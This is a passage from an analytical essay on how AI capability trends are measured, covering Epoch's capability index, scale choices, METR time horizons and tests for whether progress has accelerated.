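Some of the differences in the table are too small to distinguish from sampling error. The third logit gain exceeds the second by 0.17, but on a benchmark with 100 questions, the standard error of that difference is about 0.7. The ceiling has a much larger effect on the third gain. With a ceiling of 97%, one more right answer in the last year would raise that gain from 2.31 to 3.02, and one fewer would lower it to 1.90.

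Fitting many benchmarks together makes the trend less dependent on any one benchmark's ceiling, but the trend still depends on the curve the analyst assumes for all of them.

### Stretching the ability scale

Any increasing function can be applied to every ability without changing the predicted scores, provided each benchmark's link function is replaced with one that undoes that function before calculating a score. The original and transformed models therefore fit the data equally well.

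The Rasch curve gives a simple example. If x is exp(ability) and d is exp(difficulty), its formula becomes

expected score = x / (x + d)

On a benchmark with a difficulty of 0, the four systems have abilities of −1.39, 0, 1.39 and 2.94 on the original scale, and 0.25, 1, 4 and 19 on the new one. The last system's expected score is 19/(19 + 1), or 95%, as before. Both versions have the same errors, AIC and accuracy on hidden scores. But ability grows by a nearly constant amount each year in the original version, and roughly quadruples each year in the new one.

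Both versions are reasonable. The chance of success depends on the difference between ability and difficulty in one, and on their ratio in the other. More data would not help an analyst choose between them, so a trend can be called "linear" or "accelerating" only on a particular scale. An analyst who wants to say more needs a reason for choosing that scale that does not come from the fit.

One possible reason is simplicity. Epoch AI's model assumes that all benchmarks have the same S-shaped curve, differing only in difficulty and slope. Most ways of stretching the scale would violate this assumption because they would bend the curves of easy and hard benchmarks in different places. The assumption is convenient, but nobody designed the benchmarks to fit it.

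### The search for a good y-axis

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, that no existing measure of AI capability has steps of a known size. In Lewis's view, the ECI shares this limitation with IQ. The steps from 85 to 100 and from 130 to 145 are equal on the IQ scale because the test's makers built it that way, but it is unclear what it would mean for the gains in intelligence to be equal. The size of a step on the ECI likewise depends on the curve its makers assumed.

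Lewis considers the choice between an S-curve and some other standard curve a minor problem because it would not change the broad picture. As evidence, Lewis reports a correlation of about 0.97 between systems' ECI values and their ranks. But the correlation can be that high even when the pace of progress doubles. If ten successive systems improve by one unit at each of the first five steps and by two units at each of the last four, their abilities have a correlation of 0.985 with their ranks, which rise by one every time.

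Lewis is more worried about the assumption that every benchmark has the same shape of curve, and about how people choose benchmarks. Designers want tests that separate the current leaders, so the tests change as the systems do. Suppose progress is slowing, but each new benchmark covers a narrower range of ability than the last. Systems would still climb from 20% to 80% on each new test as quickly as before, and an index based on wrong estimates of those ranges could show steady growth.

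The ECI's growth appears to have sped up in 2024. Around that time, developers began releasing reasoning systems, which work through a problem at length before answering, and many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared. According to Lewis, benchmarks released from 2024 on have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones, or about twice as steep without the penalty on large parameters in the older version of the index.

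Steeper slopes do not bias the index if the fit estimates them correctly. A rise from 20% to 80% is 2.77 logits, or 1.39 units of ability if the benchmark's slope is 2. But if the penalty lowers the estimated slope to 1.5, the same rise becomes 1.85 units, which is a third too large. The penalty could therefore exaggerate progress on the newer tests, and refitting the index with weaker penalties would show by how much.

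A change in what the tests measure is harder to correct. If newer benchmarks demand more reasoning, and developers have trained newer systems to reason, the index's apparent gain in general ability will be partly due to the new mix of tests. Lewis concedes in the comments that this need not be a mistake, because the work people care about may also demand more reasoning as it gets harder.

A commenter on the post asked what evidence would settle the matter and suggested three checks:

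- refit the ECI with other common curves
- score each system only on benchmarks that existed before it
- let a benchmark's slope differ between systems released before and after it

Lewis expected the acceleration to survive a change of curve and to shrink only slightly on older benchmarks, so that result would not be very persuasive. If the acceleration disappeared, that would be strong evidence against it. Survival does seem to be weak evidence when only the curve changes, because a distortion shared by all the benchmarks could survive too. Using older benchmarks is a better way to check whether designers have built benchmarks around the newest systems, but it would not remove benchmarks built around those systems' immediate predecessors. It also leaves fewer mid-range scores, since old benchmarks saturate.

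### Growth and breaks in the ECI

Ho and colleagues found that the frontier grew by 0.55 units a year, and they also tested whether the pace had changed. The best-fitting break was in April 2024, and growth after it was 1.95 times as fast as before. In simulations, their method detected an acceleration within two to three months, but it had an average false-alarm rate of 38%.

That false-alarm rate makes an early alarm hard to interpret. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that progress has just sped up. Even if the method catches every real acceleration, an alarm raises that chance only to 40%. False alarms arise partly because the method searches many possible dates for a break, and one will usually fit well by luck. A significance test that treats the date as fixed in advance will therefore overstate the evidence for a break. A change of pace that has lasted two years is more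 credible than one that appeared last quarter.

Epoch AI later split systems into reasoning and non-reasoning groups and fitted a separate line to the record-setting systems in each. On data from 1 September 2026, the reasoning line rose by 14 ECI points a year, compared with 6 for the non-reasoning line. The reasoning line covers 13 systems, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The non-reasoning line covers 10, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

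The lower slope depends heavily on GPT-4, which is almost a year older than the next system on its line. Refitting that line to Epoch's published values without GPT-4 raises its slope from 6.4 to 10.8 points a year. The reasoning slope is then 1.3 times as steep as the other, instead of 2.2 times. Removing the two oldest reasoning systems only raises their slope from 14.2 to 14.6.

GPT-4 matters so much because the frontier hardly moved in the year after its release. GPT-4 scored 126.2, and Claude 3 Opus scored 126.5 in February 2024. Over the following year, the highest score among systems without reasoning rose to 137.6. Faster growth therefore seems to have begun in early 2024, some months before the first reasoning systems, which is consistent with the April break that Ho and colleagues found. The evidence that growth has accelerated since 2023 is stronger than the evidence that reasoning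 caused all of the acceleration.

The scale could still explain the break between the two trends. The older line runs from 126 to 138 points and the reasoning line from 137 to 162, so they hardly overlap. If every point below 137 represented 2.2 times as much ability as a point above it, both groups would have improved at the same rate. Any comparison of an earlier and a later frontier has this weakness, because a rising frontier occupies different parts of the scale at different times. But the scale would explain the break only if every benchmark's curve bent at the same level of ability, whether the benchmark was easy or hard. A real change of pace is a simpler explanation, at least for a change this large.

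Other measures give partial support. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI found an acceleration in three of four capability measures. The exception was WeirdML V2, a machine-learning benchmark. This may be because systems take WeirdML without external tools, a setup that developers' recent training has not focused on. The test could also have missed a real acceleration, because only about a year of WeirdML scores predates reasoning systems. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where software can check answers and developers can reward correct ones during training, so progress in other subjects may not have accelerated as much.

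The newest scores are higher than the reasoning line predicted. Extending Epoch AI's line to 9 November 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, gives 168, with a 90% prediction interval of 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 scored 174, at the top of the interval and about five months ahead of the line. Bogaart and colleagues call the jump notable but caution that it is one data point.

Epoch calculated the interval by refitting the line to 500 resampled versions of the index and adding the usual scatter of systems around it. Every version assumes the same S-curve, so the interval does not account for error in the shape of the scale. The comparison also mixes two methods, because the line comes from the least-squares index and Fable's score from the Bayesian one.

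The revision probably did not change the slope much. Bogaart and colleagues report that scores moved by about one point on average for systems stronger than GPT-4, but give no new slope. A one-point change in Claude Fable 5's score would change the slope between GPT-5 and Fable 5 by 1.2 points a year, which is small compared with the difference between 6 and 14. Individual scores near the top can move more. GPT-6 Astra now has 169 points, three more than in Lee's report, though new benchmark results may explain part of the difference. The newest systems also tend to get perfect benchmark scores most often, so the sensitivity to clipping that Tim H found could affect the end of the trend most.

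### Votes and time horizons

Arena ratings also give a trend, but in rating points. In the votes that Chen and colleagues studied, the average rating of participating systems rose by about 195 points a year. On the chess scale, the odds of a typical system beating a fixed opponent therefore roughly tripled every year. A steady rise in rating points is thus exponential growth in odds. The slope also depends on how many prompts are easy enough to end in ties.

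A plot of each system's rating against its release date shows the frontier better than the average rating does, because the average also depends on which systems the site offers. But the ratings of old and new systems still come from different voters with changing standards.

METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, measures AI capability in human working time instead of test scores. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks. A system's time horizon is how long those people take on tasks that the system has a 50% chance of completing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. Public systems now have horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025.

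The basic calculation fits a logistic curve to each system's successes and failures:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(human time)

where p is the chance of success. At the horizon, p is 50% and the left side is zero, so log₂(horizon) = α/β. This is the familiar model of ability minus difficulty, with the logarithm of human time in place of an estimated difficulty.

Time has a true zero and a familiar unit, but an analyst can still describe progress in hours or in doublings. Lewis compares Claude Opus 4.5, which has a horizon of 293 minutes, with Claude Opus 4.6, which has a horizon of 719 minutes. That update added more minutes than all the progress from the beginning of computing to Opus 4.5, but it was 1.3 doublings, compared with the 14 doublings needed to get from one second to 293 minutes.

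Few people would accept the first description, so Lewis suspects that capability rises roughly with the logarithm of the horizon. The time a person needs may grow exponentially as a task becomes harder for them. The ECI's nearly straight line and METR's exponential curve would then show much the same trend on different scales. At the reported rates, one doubling of the horizon corresponds to about four ECI points.

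#### What a tenfold increase means

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested the assumption that task difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. They analysed METR's data on 26 systems and 228 tasks, grouped into 79 families of similar tasks. They replaced the straight line with a monotone spline, a flexible curve that never falls, and used the same curve for all systems.

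The fuller model also estimates a separate difficulty for each task and allows for similarities within families. It treats repeated runs as partly redundant because a system's runs on the same task all agreed in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the runs were independent.

The spline was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. A task that takes a person 30 minutes was therefore hardly more difficult for AI systems than one that takes 2 minutes. Raising a system's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes needs much less extra ability than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian checked their two models on families held out of the fit, and both predicted success better than the straight line on all 12 measures. Most of the gain came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

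If ability grows steadily, the horizon rises quickly through a flat stretch, where longer tasks are hardly any harder, and then slows down. The plot would show a burst of progress caused by the tasks rather than the systems. The straight-line fit smooths over this burst. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled the abilities from their own model, the results nearly matched METR's horizons, and did so more closely than their own horizons did. METR's curve may therefore track ability better than it tracks the length of tasks that systems can complete.

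This does not undermine the exponential trend, which Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge. The fit does not use release dates, so the model did not create the trend. The issue still matters for forecasts, because the longest tasks in the dataset take about 30 hours and the curve could be flat or steep beyond that. Extending the line to a one-month horizon assumes that month-long tasks are harder than day-long ones by the amount the line implies.

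#### How stable is the doubling time?

Several analysts have varied the method or the data:

| Source | What changed | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR, January 2026 | set of tasks | doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days |
| ErnestScribbler | treatment of human times | doubling time moved by less than 10% |
| *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons* | shape of each system's success curve | 111 to 130 days, depending on the measure |

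ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, studied the uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The usual calculation ignores people's failed attempts, and for some tasks METR has only an estimate of the human time. Including the failures raised horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time hardly changed, because multiplying every human time by the same number shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope.

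An error in the human task times that grows with task length would change the slope of the trend line. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. If the people timed on the eight-hour tasks were twice as fast as those timed on the one-hour tasks, the slower group would need 16 hours for the eight-hour tasks. A measured rise from one to eight hours would then really be a rise from one to 16, which is four doublings instead of three, and the true doubling time would be a quarter shorter than the measured one.

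*Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons* replaces the logistic curve with isotonic regression, which assumes only that success rates fall as tasks get longer. The doubling time for 18 frontier systems remained about four months. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports very similar trends for horizons at 50% and 80% success. Estimating a horizon at 99% success would require many more tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the estimate.

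Changing the tasks had the largest effect. When METR (2026) updated its task set, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. Lower early estimates and higher late ones made the trend steeper, shortening the doubling time from 109 days to 89 and raising the implied yearly growth from tenfold to seventeenfold. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, so neither doubling time is simply an error.

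Lewis points to a related problem with the acceleration in 2024. METR's task set combines very short tasks, often a single action, with longer ones that take many steps, and the trend steepens near the boundary between the two groups. Long tasks may separate systems more sharply. If a system's success rate on each step rises from 95% to 97%, its logit for one step rises by 0.53. For a task of 20 such steps, the success rate rises from 36% to 54%, a gain of 0.76 logits. Steady progress on single steps could therefore look like an acceleration when the trend moves from the short tasks to the longer ones.

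The ECI also gained many multi-step benchmarks at about that time, so the two measures may share a distortion instead of confirming each other. An analyst could test this hypothesis by fitting the horizon trend to the longer tasks alone and checking whether the break disappears.

### Slopes in assessments of AI developers

Developers now use such trends to judge whether AI is speeding up its own development. According to the summary *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic has an internal version of the ECI that combines public benchmarks with its own. Anthropic introduced it when evaluating Claude Mythos Preview under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which links safeguards to the capabilities of its systems. A change in the index's slope may be a sign of faster research, but extra computing power or staff could also cause it.

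METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on confidential information from the company. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarises METR's finding as capabilities advancing at about twice their rate between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI's contribution to research, and its evidence includes progress on the ECI since October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how METR separated AI's contribution from other causes.

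Epoch AI's public values allow a rough check of the acceleration itself. From Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic's best score rose by 12.9 points a year. The later rate depends on where the calculation ends:

| Last system included | Points a year since Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Ratio to the earlier rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | 16.4 | 1.3 |
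| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 22.4 | 1.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 24.4 | 1.9 |

The public scores are consistent with a doubling, but Anthropic released Fable 5 twelve days after Opus 4.8, and that one release raised the ratio from 1.3 to 1.7. The last row also mixes the old and new versions of the index.

A ratio of slopes does not depend on the scale's zero point or unit, but transforming the scale nonlinearly changes it. In the series at the start of this section, the last gain is 0.5 times the first in percentage points, 1.1 times in logits, and 1.6 times in logits with a ceiling of 97%. If a developer had promised a safety review whenever progress reached 1.5 times its earlier pace, whether the review took place would depend on how many of the benchmark's questions the developer believed were faulty. Such a rule should therefore specify the benchmarks, the curve and the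 treatment of perfect scores in advance.

### Checks for a forecaster

A forecaster should refit the whole series with several curves, ceilings and clipping values, and publish the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one for each fit. Refitting without the first system, and then without the last, would show whether either one influences the trend line, as GPT-4 influenced Epoch's older line. If the analysis uses a dynamic model, the forecaster should also try several values for the step variance and publish the ratio for each.

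Simulations can show how often the analysis finds a break that is not there. The forecaster generates scores from systems that improve at a constant rate, with the same release dates, missing results and noise as the real data, and then runs every step of the analysis on them, including the search for the best break date. Repeating this with simulated systems whose improvement accelerates shows how often the analysis would miss an acceleration. Simulating benchmarks that become steeper over time would also test Lewis's explanation directly.

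Comparisons of how long systems took to get from one level of ability to another do not depend on how the scale is stretched, provided the order of scores stays the same. In Epoch AI's data, the frontier took 21 months to go from GPT-4, at 126 points, to o1, at 143. The Chinese developer DeepSeek went from slightly below GPT-4 to above o1 in 17 months, between May 2024 and September 2025. DeepSeek would still be faster on a stretched scale, although errors in the estimates could reverse the result. This does not prove that the whole field sped up, since a follower can copy methods that the leaders had to invent.

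Forecasts are easier to judge when they are about scores or tasks. Epoch AI publishes curves that convert an ECI value into an expected score on each benchmark. The choice of scale can affect these forecasts too. Suppose the last system in the 20-50-80-95 series scores 20% on a harder benchmark with the same slope and no ceiling, and the forecaster expects next year's gain to equal this year's. The predicted score is 54% in ordinary logits, but 72% if the forecaster assumes the old benchmark has a ceiling of 97%. Next year's result would help show which assumption forecasts better.

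Old data can provide the same test without the wait. A straight line through the six record-setting reasoning systems from o1-mini to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, predicts a frontier of 162.0 points on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 came out that day and scored 162.5. The same line predicts 167.9 for 9 November, six points below Fable 5.2's score. Even the successful June forecast benefited from some hindsight, because Epoch calculated the six early values from an index that already included later systems and benchmarks. A fair test would refit the index using only the scores available in August 2025 and repeat the forecast on several scales.
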